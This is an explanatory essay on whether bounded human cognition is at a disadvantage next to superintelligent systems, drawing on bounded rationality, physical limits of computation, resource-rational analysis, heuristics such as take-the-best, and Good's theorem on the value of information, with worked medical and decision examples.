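# Is bounded cognition a disadvantage next to superintelligent systems?

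## What does it mean for a mind to be bounded, and would a superintelligence be bounded too?

Bounded cognition is thinking under limits of time, computation, memory, data or point of view. All human thinking is bounded in this way. Its study goes back to the 1950s, when the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon introduced bounded rationality, an account of how agents choose sensibly when they cannot compute the best option. Progress in artificial intelligence has since raised the question of whether human understanding and judgement would be inferior to those of minds with vastly more time, memory and data, and if so, at what.

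A hospital case shows how different the limits are. A sixty-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department short of breath. A doctor, who has ten minutes with her, and a far more capable computer system must each judge whether she has a clot in her lung. Both have the same record and blood results.

### Resources, evidence and standpoint

The doctor has limited time, memory and computation. She can hold only a handful of findings in mind at once. With another hour she might notice that two of the patient's medicines interact, whereas the system can check every pair in a moment.

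Missing evidence limits both the doctor and the system. If nobody has scanned the patient's lungs, neither can produce the scan by thinking harder. Whichever is more intelligent may learn more from the blood results and see sooner which test to order, but still has to wait for the result.

A mind's standpoint is the position from which it observes and the concepts it brings. The doctor at the bedside notices that the patient winces as she breathes in, which nobody has entered in the record. The system works from the record, in the categories the hospital's staff used. Concepts can matter even when two minds have the same evidence. A physician who had never learned that clots travel in the blood could list every symptom correctly and still miss the diagnosis.

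We can tell these limits apart by asking what would ease them. A faster computer eases a shortage of resources but can't supply a missing scan, and the scan is of little use to a physician who lacks the concept of a travelling clot.

The psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, traces much of what is distinctive about human intelligence to limited time, computation and communication. A person has to learn everything from well under a million hours of experience, with one brain of fixed capacity, and cannot copy its contents into anyone else's. These limits overlap, since a short life restricts both a person's resources and the evidence they can gather. Machines need not share these constraints. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Griffiths equates to more than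 5,000 years of continuous speech. Engineers can also copy what one system has learned directly into another.

### Superintelligence and its three forms

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) quotes I. J. Good, who in 1966 had already imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Thorstad notes that some commentators doubt that general intelligence is a coherent concept. Bostrom's definition avoids much of this problem because it compares performance domain by domain rather than on a single scale. The definition also does not predict that such a mind will exist. Thorstad thinks the case for explosive growth in machine intelligence is weak, and someone who agrees with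 him can still ask what a superintelligence would mean for human judgement.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence he describes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster, so time limits it less. At ten thousand times human speed, the doctor's ten minutes would hold about ten weeks of thought. A laboratory test that takes an hour would feel more than a year long, because faster thinking alone does not make the results arrive sooner.

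A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that work together well enough to outperform any existing thinker or organisation by a wide margin. It relaxes the limits on memory and data, and to some extent the limit of a single standpoint, since its members can have met different patients and trained in different traditions. Its weak point is coordination. According to the guide, ten people looking for one fact find it only a little sooner than one person does, while one person working ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time. The guide suggests that a comparable fast mind could do anything a collective can, and could even match its variety of knowledge and approach by trying different approaches at different times. That works better for methods than for positions, because a mind can switch methods at will but can't see a patient wince if it wasn't in the room.

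A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter. It relaxes the limit on which ideas a mind can form and use, the conceptual side of standpoint. The usual comparison is with other animals. A chimpanzee with a thousand years to study the patient's blood results would not arrive at a diagnosis. Bostrom expects that any of the three forms of superintelligence could in time build the other two, so the differences between them may matter less in the long run.

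### Why the larger mind is finite too

A superintelligence would be bounded too, even if it were vastly more capable than we are. Digital hardware does have large advantages over the brain. According to *Superintelligence 5*, its components run about ten million times as fast as neurons, and its internal signals travel about two million times as fast as nerve impulses. But any software has to run on some hardware, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy stresses in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), and physics sets limits on speed, memory and communication that no design can remove. Speed also requires resources, and *Less is More* (2025) attributes the quick answers of today's language models to heavy parallel hardware and to training that can last for weeks.

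In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd calculated how fast a computer could possibly run. A physical system needs a minimum time to pass from one distinguishable state to another, and the more energy it has, the shorter that time can be. A computer with energy E can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a one-kilogram machine that turned its whole mass into usable energy (E = mc²), the maximum is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, though Lloyd does not claim that anyone will build such a machine. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly. Memory is also limited by how many distinct states the matter can take. *Is the Universe roughly-tuned for computing?* (2015) puts this limit at about 10³¹ bits for a kilogram of matter in a litre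 of space.

Even these enormous figures are small compared with the number of possibilities in many ordinary problems. If the patient's record holds 200 yes-or-no findings, the machine would need about 94 years to examine every possible combination, at one operation each. With 300 findings, it would need about 10³² years. A superintelligence would have to leave most possibilities unexamined, as a doctor does, and would need good ways of choosing which to examine.

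AIXI, a theoretical reasoner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is free of this problem. It considers every environment that a computer program could describe, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. No machine can run it because it would have to search through infinitely many environments, as *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) explains. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can even produce a series of provisional answers that is sure to settle on the choice AIXI would make in its standard form. The paper also describes a version that comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward. A program can produce provisional answers that eventually settle on this version's choice, but there is no way to tell when it has run for long enough.

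AIXI also shows which limits would remain even with unlimited computation. It still learns only from the observations it receives. Its starting weights depend on which reference computer is used to measure the lengths of programs, so it also has something like a standpoint.

A mind is also limited by being part of the world it is trying to know. The physicist David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) treats anything that observes, predicts or remembers as a device that takes a question and answers yes or no. Its proofs extend the liar paradox. To illustrate, suppose a lamp is wired to light exactly when the device answers "no", and the device is asked whether the lamp will be lit. If it answers "yes", the lamp stays dark, and if it answers "no", the lamp lights, so it is wrong either way. Wolpert's *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017)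 adds that these results hold in any universe that contains such agents, even if they can compute more than any ordinary computer could. This rules out a mind that is right about everything, but it doesn't bring a superintelligence close to the human level, since a system that is wrong about the lamp may still diagnose lung disease better than any doctor.

So the comparison is between a smaller bounded mind and a larger one. If being bounded were enough to discredit a judgement, it would discredit the superintelligence's judgements too. Size may still matter a great deal, since people can diagnose diseases and mice can't, though both are finite. A critic of human judgement has to show that the extra capacity makes a difference to the question at hand, and how much.

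### Probability, value and rules of thumb

In most of this literature, probability means a degree of belief, or how confident someone is that a statement is true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A prior is the degree of belief held before seeing new evidence. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 patients like the one above have a clot. The doctor's prior is then 2 per cent. She orders a test that comes back positive for 90 per cent of patients with a clot and 10 per cent of those without. Out of 1,000 patients, 18 with a clot and 98 without will test positive, so a positive result should raise her confidence to 18 in 116, or about 15.5 per cent. Someone with a different prior would reach a different degree of confidence from the same result.

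Expected value is a way to choose actions based on beliefs about their outcomes. To calculate it for an action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a drug prevents a further clot in 30 of every 100 patients who already have one, and causes serious bleeding in 2 of every 100 who take it. Giving it to 1,000 patients with a positive test would prevent about 47 clots and cause 20 bleeds. Giving it to 1,000 untested patients would prevent 6 clots and still cause 20 bleeds. If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the doctor should treat patients who test positive but not those who are untested.

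*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) follows the field's standard textbook in calling an agent perfectly rational if it always picks the option with the highest expected value. In most settings that is not a realistic goal. Real decision-makers use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that ignore some of the information to reach a good enough answer quickly. One example is "Scan anyone who is breathless and has a swollen calf."

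### Four ways to do worse

A bounded mind might be at a disadvantage in forming accurate beliefs, choosing well, understanding, or deciding what matters. This may be true of some of these but not others.

More accurate beliefs lead to better choices less often than one might expect. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's survey reports a common division between epistemic rationality, which concerns what to believe, and practical rationality, which concerns what to do. On the figures above, the drug is worth giving to any patient whose chance of a clot is above roughly 7 per cent. If the doctor puts the chance at 15 per cent and the system, making better use of the same evidence, correctly puts it at 40, both give the drug. The system's greater accuracy changes the treatment only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of the 7 per cent line. An agent can also be sure to work out the best action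 eventually but do so too late to act on it, which the same survey lists as calculative rationality.

Understanding means grasping why something is so, not just having the correct answer. Griffiths illustrates the difference with the Rubik's cube. Researchers used a great deal of computing power to find the shortest solution from every starting position, which never takes more than 20 moves, but those solutions sit in a gigantic lookup table with little structure. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and proceed by subgoals such as finishing one side. A reader can understand far more about the cube from the booklet than from the table. A lookup table is not a superintelligence, and a larger mind might have both the short solutions and a deeper grasp of the cube than any person. The example shows only that being right and understanding are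 separate achievements, so evidence of one is not enough to establish the other.

Deciding what matters is a different task again. The calculation above treated a clot and a bleed as equally bad. Suppose the patient watched her father die of a bleed in the brain, and counts a bleed as three times as bad as another clot. For patients with a positive test, the 20 bleeds now count as much as 60 clots, more than the 47 clots the drug prevents, so she has reason to refuse it even if she accepts every probability. If some weights are mistaken, a more powerful mind may be better at finding the mistake. But if the weighing is hers to do, the system's greater accuracy about clots gives it no authority over how she weighs them against bleeds. Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference holds that people should follow a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely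 to be true. Extending that claim to her reasons for refusing the drug takes a further argument.

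## How can a mind with little time, memory and data judge well?

Herbert Simon argued in two papers, published in 1955 and 1956, that a sensible agent often sets a standard, considers options one at a time and takes the first that meets it, rather than looking for the best. He called this satisficing, after a Northumbrian word for satisfying. A couple satisfice if they buy the first three-bedroom house they can afford, without finding out whether a later one would have suited them better.

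The right standard depends on how much trouble it is to keep looking. Suppose the couple would score houses anywhere from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the trouble of each viewing is as bad for them as losing 2 points of quality. They should hold out for a score of 80. Once they find an 80, one more viewing has a 1 in 5 chance of turning up something better, by 10 points on average, so the expected gain of 2 points only makes up for the trouble. If each viewing were as bad as losing 8 points, they should settle for 60. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) reports that economists have shown satisficing with an adjustable standard to be the best available strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

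Simon thought that people satisfice partly because some problems are too large to solve optimally, not only because their minds are small. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) illustrates his point with chess. A best way to play exists, but neither Garry Kasparov nor the computer Deep Blue could find it, because there are far too many sequences of moves to check. Even a much larger mind would have to settle for good enough moves.

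### Counting the cost of thinking

"Good enough" is a vague standard. Griffiths (2019), in *Humans*, recalls a letter in which Simon defended the vagueness of bounded rationality as a way to make people think about alternatives. In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian used a more exact standard, which they called bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program that the machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this lower standard, even if no program the machine can run is perfectly rational.

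Lieder and Griffiths apply the idea to people under the name of resource rationality. Leaving out some detail, their formula for the best method of reaching a judgement is:

best method = the method *h* that maximises E[*u*(result of *h*)] − E[cost of *h*]

Here *u* is the value of the judgement or decision that the method produces, and E is the expected value. The cost is whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. The formula compares only methods that a human brain can carry out. People don't know exactly what sort of world they are in, so a fuller version averages over all the possibilities that fit their information.

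Finding the best method for solving a problem looks harder than the problem itself. Lieder and Griffiths reply that nobody has to find it on the spot, because people already have workable methods from evolution, childhood and practice. They do not expect these methods to be perfect, because the processes that produced them are also limited.

In a simple example of the formula, a slow thinker and a fast thinker estimate the same number, and each starts with a guess that is 16 units off. Every step of thought halves the error. Each step also carries a penalty of 1.5 units for the slow thinker and 0.1 for the fast one, and a unit of penalty is as bad as a unit of error.

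| Steps of thought | Remaining error | Error plus cost, slow thinker | Error plus cost, fast thinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 9.5 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2 | **6.5** | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 8 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 9.25 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 10.625 | **0.825** |
| 8 | 0.0625 | 12.0625 | 0.8625 |

The slow thinker should stop after three steps, with an error of 2, because a fourth step would reduce the error by 1 but add a penalty of 1.5. The fast thinker should take seven steps, which leaves an error of 0.125. The slow thinker's estimate stays biased towards the first guess, but this bias is rational, since taking seven steps would raise the slow thinker's total of error and penalties from 6.5 to more than 10. The fast thinker is still more accurate and has a lower total.

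Anchoring is a real bias of this kind. In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number that came up, then asked them to estimate the percentage. People gave higher estimates when the wheel had shown a higher number, apparently because they started from that number and adjusted too little.

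Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, modelled the adjustment as a series of small random changes that would reach the correct probabilities if continued long enough. They found that a mind of limited speed may do best to stop early, while its estimates still lean towards the starting value. If people do this, they should adjust less when slowness is heavily penalised and more when errors are. (In the example above, penalising errors four times as heavily would move the slow thinker's best stopping point from three steps to five.) Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, whether people came up with the starting number themselves or got it from the experimenter.

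*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) reports that in earlier studies, paying people to be accurate had usually failed to reduce the influence of a number supplied by the experimenter. Experiments from 2010 suggested that this was because people who want to be accurate adjust further from the number only if they know which direction to adjust in.

Griffiths's talk gives a similar explanation of why people overestimate the risk of shark attacks and plane crashes. To decide whether to do something, a person can imagine a few ways it might turn out and judge by those. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, someone who imagines ten pulls of the trigger, each with its true 1 in 6 chance of firing, has about a 16 per cent chance of never imagining the gun firing, and would then think the game safe. Judgments based on a few imagined outcomes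 vary least if each outcome comes to mind in proportion to its probability multiplied by how good or bad it would be. People who think this way will seldom overlook a possible disaster, but they will overestimate its chance because it comes to mind more often than it happens.

A more powerful mind would need to know about these limits to understand us. As Griffiths points out, a superintelligence that watched people fail to cure cancer should not conclude that they don't want a cure.

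### Are people in fact resource-rational?

In some laboratory tasks, people seem to come fairly close to making the best use of limited time. In one set of planning problems that Lieder and Griffiths describe, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent. Their planning agreed with the ideal strategy only about 55 per cent of the time, so many of their departures from it must have made little difference to that trade-off. But when people have to judge which way a cloud of dots is moving, and earn more by getting through more trials, they collect too much evidence before they answer.

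Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present their approach mainly as a way of building models. One difficulty is that a researcher can often make behaviour look rational by assuming the right costs. If someone stops after three steps in the example above, an observer can infer that each step cost between 1 and 2 units, but only by assuming that the person stopped at the best point. The behaviour then can't be evidence for that assumption. To test it, the observer would have to measure the cost of a step in some other way. Lieder and Griffiths accept this, but acknowledge that in practice researchers often have to estimate mental limits by fitting a model to people's behaviour.

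The journal published their article with replies from other researchers, several of whom were unconvinced. The philosopher Matteo Colombo accepts resource rationality as a research method but not as a standard for judging people, and asks why anyone ought to meet it. Defenders of expected value can support their own standard with arguments such as the proof that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Colombo doubts that these arguments still hold once the time and effort of thinking are counted. He also asks how far a person may fall short before we call it an error, since even a resource-rational mind may have to use rules of thumb to choose its rules of thumb.

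A group led by Harald Atmanspacher objects to Lieder and Griffiths's heavy reliance on ordinary probability theory, in which the number of combinations to consider grows exponentially with the number of variables. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. The group proposes using a kind of probability borrowed from quantum theory, which it argues is less demanding for a limited mind.

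The historians Henry Cowles and Jamie Kreiner point out that we can't tell whether people used their resources well until we know what they were trying to do. In early medieval Europe, wealthy Christians gave land and treasure to found monasteries, and some of their heirs thought this was a waste. The donors expected a reward in the afterlife, and their generosity also brought them political standing. Lieder and Griffiths's formula can include such aims, but a researcher has to discover them first.

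Some bad choices have little to do with limited thinking. After Griffiths's talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod noted that people eat too much sugar and fat even though they know it harms them. Griffiths agreed that his account does not cover everything.

The theory also implies that people will reason badly about some subjects. Evolution and experience can improve a way of thinking only if its mistakes have consequences. Lieder and Griffiths give astronomy and philosophy as examples of subjects on which a person's beliefs may hardly affect their survival or rewards. A resource-rational mind should put little effort into such subjects, even if that makes it less accurate. So even if people are resource-rational, this is no reason to trust their intuitions about the origin of the universe.

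### How limits shape human intelligence

Griffiths argues that many of the abilities we associate with human intelligence exist because of our limits. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would be killed before seeing enough of them. Even in safer surroundings, a short life leaves limited time to use what one learns, so it makes sense to explore when young and rely on existing knowledge later. People therefore have to learn quickly from a few examples, which they can do only if they start with good assumptions about the world. Griffiths suggests that evolution provided those assumptions, much as engineers can train a system on many related tasks so that it picks up new ones quickly.

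Limited computation makes people break large problems into parts, as when they solve a Rubik's cube one side at a time. A system with enough computing power could plan to the end without these stages. Expert Go players have found the best programs' moves alien because they could not see what each move was for. The program may have chosen a move only because it made a win slightly more likely many turns later.

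People cannot copy the contents of one brain into another, so they have developed language, teaching, writing and institutions such as scientific journals. These let a group reach conclusions that no member has worked out alone. Suppose that 20 of the 100 adults in a village believe a certain berry is poisonous and 80 believe it is safe. Someone eats the berry and falls ill, which is four times as likely if the berry is poisonous. Each child then chooses an adult to learn from, and is four times as likely to choose any given adult who thinks the berry is poisonous as any given adult who thinks it is safe. About half of the next generation will believe the berry is poisonous. Bayes' rule, which gave the doctor's new degree of belief after a positive test, also gives 50 per cent for one person who began with a prior of 20 per cent. Griffiths compares this kind of learning to the particle filter,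 an algorithm that spreads such a calculation over many simple processors.

None of this shows that a mind without these limits would be worse off. Griffiths concludes that machines with different limits may have a different kind of intelligence. He expects them to need human-like solutions when they face human-like conditions, as a space probe would with little power and a slow connection to Earth. People may also get more from each unit of thought than a machine does and still lose to it. In his talk, Griffiths describes Kasparov as playing chess on the energy of a light bulb and considering perhaps three moves a second. Deep Blue, which used far more energy and considered far more moves a second, won their 1997 match.

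### When ignoring information improves a judgement

The rules of thumb discussed so far save effort but lose some accuracy. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that ignoring information can make a judgement more accurate, even when gathering information and thinking take no effort. They call such cases less-is-more effects.

Their main example is take-the-best, a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The person has several cues, such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. They rank the cues by how often each has pointed to the right answer in the past, then go down the list until they reach one on which the two cities differ. They choose the city that cue points to and ignore the remaining cues. If the best cue is the football team and only one city has one, they pick that city, even if five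 weaker cues all point to the other.

In 1999 Gigerenzer and two colleagues tested take-the-best on 20 data sets, on subjects including school drop-out rates and house prices. They compared it mainly with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that works out how much weight to give each cue. Regression better matched the cases used to set its weights, but take-the-best was more accurate on average on new cases, although it looked up only 2.4 cues per decision while regression used 7.7. Even tallying, which counts the cues on each side and gives them equal weight, predicted better than regression. Experienced decision theorists whom Gigerenzer's group asked to guess the result typically expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

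Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results using London's daily temperatures in 2000. They took random samples of 30 days and fitted polynomial curves to them. Polynomials of higher degree are more flexible. A curve of degree 3 can change direction at most twice, and one of degree 12 up to eleven times. The more flexible the curve, the more closely it matched the 30 days in the sample. But as flexibility increased, the errors in predicting new observations fell at first and then rose again, and the curves of degree 4 predicted best. The most flexible curves had fitted chance events, such as an odd warm spell, along with the seasonal pattern.

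The error in a prediction has three sources:

total error = (bias)² + variance + noise

Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias*, illustrate bias, variance and noise with an invented place where the true temperature curve is known to be a polynomial of degree 3. They take several samples of 30 days, fit a curve to each, and average the curves. Bias is the gap between this average curve and the true one. Variance is how widely the separate curves scatter around their average. Noise is the random error in the observations, which no method can predict. Straight lines and curves of degree 2 are biased because they cannot take the true shape. Curves of degree 3 or more have no bias, but their variance increases with each further degree. A curve of degree 2 predicts better than a curve of degree 10 because its bias and variance together add less error than the variance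 of the degree 10 curve.

A biased forecaster can be much more accurate than an unbiased one. Suppose one weather forecaster is too high by 6 degrees half the time and too low by 6 the other half. Her bias is zero and her variance is 36, so her mean squared error is 36, before any noise. Another is always too high, by 1 degree half the time and by 5 the other half. His bias is 3 and his variance is 4, so his mean squared error is only 3² + 4 = 13, before any noise.

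Take-the-best succeeds by keeping variance low. The cues in a real problem often overlap. For example, a city with a top football team may also be likely to have a university. Most rival methods try to estimate these overlaps, but their estimates are unreliable when they have few examples. Take-the-best ignores the overlaps. When Brighton changed the rule to account for them, its accuracy on the city problem fell to that of the more complex methods.

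The rule does not always do best. In an artificial environment where the cues did not overlap and usefulness fell steeply from one cue to the next, the version that checked for overlaps did better. Tallying works best when the outcome is hard to predict, the cues overlap, and there are at most about ten examples per cue.

Researchers have also disagreed about how much data complex methods need to catch up. In 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best with a neural network and several other methods on the city problem. Take-the-best did at least as well as all of them when the methods learned from up to 40 per cent of the cities, but fell behind when they learned from more. Brighton later pointed out that some of the test cities were ones the methods had already seen, which favours methods that fit past cases too closely. When he tested them only on new cities, take-the-best did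 better than the others at every sample size. The other methods in these tests all date from the 1990s or earlier and learned from small sets of data, so the results are weak evidence of how simple rules would fare against current AI systems.

### Starting small

Limits may also help with language learning. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that children learn languages better than adults partly because they take in less at once, which keeps them from considering overly complicated patterns. Jeffrey Elman's 1993 experiments with neural networks seemed to confirm this. Networks that began with restricted resources learned an artificial grammar better than those that had full capacity from the start, which tended to get stuck on poor solutions. In 2001 Alan Kersten and Julie Earles found that adults learned a miniature language better if they first met it in small segments. Vikranth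 Bejjanki and Richard Aslin cite all three in their reply to Lieder and Griffiths as signs that limited resources can be useful.

Attempts to repeat Elman's result have been less successful. In 1999 Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reported that similar networks could learn such grammars without starting small. Starting small hindered learning as they made the artificial languages more like English. It is therefore doubtful that a limited memory explains why children learn languages so well.

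Even if Elman was right, his result would not favour small minds as such. He restricted his networks at first and then lifted the restriction, and the designer of a much larger system could do the same. The adults in Kersten and Earles's study kept their adult memory capacity throughout and benefited from a change in the lessons.

### Do simple rules favour smaller minds?

The experiments on take-the-best compared methods, and a larger mind can use a simple method too. So the success of take-the-best doesn't show that a small mind can judge better than a large one when data are scarce. Given 30 days of London temperatures, a superintelligence could fit a curve of degree 4 as easily as Gigerenzer and Brighton did. Statisticians with plenty of computing power already make this kind of choice. For example, Brighton and Gigerenzer note that ridge regression shrinks the weights given to the cues,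 which introduces some bias but lowers variance.

A mind can find out whether a simple rule suits a problem by setting aside some of its data and checking which method predicts them best. More computing power lets it test more methods, though with very little data one of them may do well by luck. Extra data help more directly because they reduce variance, so the mind can safely use a more flexible method and find patterns that a simple rule would miss.

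A powerful mind could do worse than a doctor with a good rule of thumb if it insisted on using all the information it had. That would be a fault in how it used its capacity, and it could adopt the doctor's rule instead.

These results help defend people against the criticism that they ignore too much information. Suppose the emergency department doctor bases her diagnosis on three of the 200 findings in the patient's record. A critic cannot conclude from this that she would have done better by using the other 197 as well. The critic would have to compare how often her rule and a fuller analysis are right about patients whose data were not used to develop either one.

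## Why expect a more powerful mind to judge better?

A critic who has never compared the doctor with the system might still have a general reason to expect the more powerful mind to judge better. Three well-known arguments of this kind concern the value of information, the more powerful mind's ability to copy the weaker one, and whether people could predict the more powerful mind's mistakes.

### The value of free information

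I. J. Good, who imagined the ultraintelligent machine, also proved a theorem about information. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) he showed that learning something for free before a decision never lowers the decision's expected value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the result in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. Applied to powerful minds, the argument goes like this:

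1. A more powerful mind can get more information about a question than a smaller one can, at almost no cost to itself.
2. Free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.
3. So the more powerful mind's decisions will have at least as high an expected value as the smaller mind's.

Suppose an engineer knows there is a 60 per cent chance that a machine's fault is in its pump and a 40 per cent chance that it is in its valve. She scores 1 for naming the right part and 0 for naming the wrong one. If she guesses now, she should name the pump, and her expected score is 0.60. She could instead run a free test that points to the right part 80 per cent of the time, whichever part is faulty. In 100 such cases, the test would point to the pump 56 times and be right in 48 of them. It would point to the valve 44 times and be right in 32. If she followed the test, she would be right 80 times,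 so her expected score would rise to 0.80.

A poor test would not lower her expected score. If it were right only 55 per cent of the time, the pump would still be the more likely cause even when the test indicated the valve. She would name the pump whatever the result, and her expected score would stay at 0.60.

The proof works because an agent who waits can choose a different action for each result, while an agent who decides now must choose one action for all of them. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise its citizens' total income after tax. If it picks the best tax regime for Alabama, the best for Alaska and so on, the total can't be lower than under a single regime for the whole country. In symbols, where *e* is a result and *a* an action:

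Σ P(*e*) × max EV(*a* given *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) × EV(*a* given *e*)

The left side is the expected value of learning the result and then taking the best action. The right side is the expected value of the best single action chosen in advance.

The expected values depend on what the agent believes about the test. If the engineer's test is right only half the time, but she believes it is right 80 per cent of the time and follows it, she will find the fault in 50 cases out of 100. She would have found it in 60 by always naming the pump. A powerful mind with false beliefs about its sources could likewise judge worse by relying on them than by ignoring them.

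Good's proof also assumes that the agent learns each result for certain. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the theorem to agents who revise their beliefs on uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse in poor light.

A more serious gap is that the theorem covers gathering new evidence but not thinking harder about existing evidence. Standard probability theory treats an agent as already knowing everything that follows logically from its evidence, so working something out has no value in the theory. The argument therefore applies to a mind with more computing power but no more data only if a calculation can be treated like a test that yields new evidence.

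### When knowing more makes things worse

"Free" has to mean that the observation uses up no money, time, opportunities or anything else. Ahmed and Salow add that making the observation must not affect anything the decision's success depends on. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* includes a case where this condition fails. Someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first read a summary that names the villain. The summary takes no effort to read, but it would spoil the novel, so a sensible reader refuses it.

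Other people's reactions can make knowledge harmful too. Suppose Ana wants to sell Ben a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good car is worth $8,000 to her and $10,000 to him, and a bad one is worth nothing to her and $2,000 to him. They always settle on a price halfway between what the car is worth to each of them. If neither knows the car's condition, it is worth an average of $4,000 to Ana and $6,000 to Ben, so she sells it for $5,000.

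Now suppose Ana has the car inspected for free, and Ben knows that she has. He realises that at any price below $8,000 she would sell only a bad car. At $8,000 or more she would sell either kind, but then he would be paying too much, since the average car is worth only $6,000 to him. So Ana can sell only a bad car, for $1,000, and has to keep a good one.

| | Ana does not know the car's condition | Ana knows, and Ben knows that she does | Ana knows, and Ben thinks she does not |
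|---|---|---|---|
| Good car | sells for $5,000 | keeps it, worth $8,000 | keeps it, worth $8,000 |
| Bad car | sells for $5,000 | sells for $1,000 | sells for $5,000 |
| Average for Ana | $5,000 | $4,500 | $6,500 |

Ana judges the car better after the inspection, yet she is worse off on average if Ben knows she had it inspected. She could refuse the inspection, but this helps only if Ben can be sure that she refused. A superintelligence might find it hard to prove that it lacks such information, because people would expect it to know more than they do. They could then refuse to deal with it, even if it judged the deals correctly.

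Schwarz gives a stranger example, in which a psychologist works out which of two boxes you would take if you had no evidence about either, and puts a dollar in that one. If you simply choose, you get the dollar. But if you first read a note that names the box with the dollar, and you are 90 per cent confident that the note is right, you would take the box it names, which is worth only 90 cents on average. You do worse because you follow slightly unreliable evidence instead of the habit that the psychologist has already taken into account. The example relies on causal decision theory, in which the value of an action depends on what it would bring about.

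Wheeler describes a common Bayesian reply that learning has a hidden cost in apparent exceptions to Good's principle. In Ana's case, the cost is a lost sale. This reply protects the argument's second premise but weakens the first, since information that a powerful mind can gather easily may still be costly in this wider sense.

Ahmed and Salow offer a case in which looking at a clock loses someone money, though it spoils no pleasure and nobody else reacts to it. The clock is unmarked and has one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position. She may bet on odd or on even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, she thinks odd and even equally likely and buys neither bet. If she looks when the hand is at 53, she can rule out everything except 52, 53 and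 54. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. If the hand is at 52, she bets on odd and also loses.

The example works only if she can't tell exactly which three positions her glance has left open. If she could, she would know that the hand is at the middle one. Philosophers disagree about whether people can be unaware of their own evidence in this way. She must also spread her confidence fairly evenly over the three positions, since with 80 per cent of it on the middle one she would bet correctly. Ahmed and Salow conclude that the sound advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first usually, but not always, achieves this. A machine that stores exact sensor readings may have less trouble knowing what its evidence is.

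### Copying the smaller mind

A larger mind's ability to adopt simple rules such as take-the-best suggests a broader argument, which doesn't depend on how good the larger mind's own methods are:

1. A mind with more resources can use any method that a smaller mind uses, and can ignore any data that the smaller mind would not have had.
2. It will do so whenever this works better than its other methods.
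3. So it will never do worse than the smaller mind.

The first premise is easy to accept for take-the-best, which can be written in a few lines of code, but harder to accept for abilities that people can't explain. Much of what a learner does depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions that let it generalize beyond the cases it has seen. Griffiths gives the example of a newborn gazelle, which can run almost at once with hardly any practice. A system can't copy a child's way of learning without the child's assumptions, which nobody has managed to write down.

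In a 2026 interview on the podcast site Preposterous Universe, Griffiths said that a child learns to use language from about five years of exposure, while today's language models train on at least a thousand times as much. He and Tom McCoy have tried to narrow this gap with meta-learning. In the inner loop of their method, a neural network learns one language from limited data. The outer loop adjusts the network's starting state so that it gets better at learning many different languages. Researchers can then examine the starting state for clues to the assumptions children might use.

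Griffiths expects that a system with more human-like assumptions would be easier for people to understand but less likely to find solutions people would miss, which he counts as both "a plus and a minus". A much larger mind could avoid this tradeoff by keeping human-like methods alongside its own, but it would still have to know when to use each.

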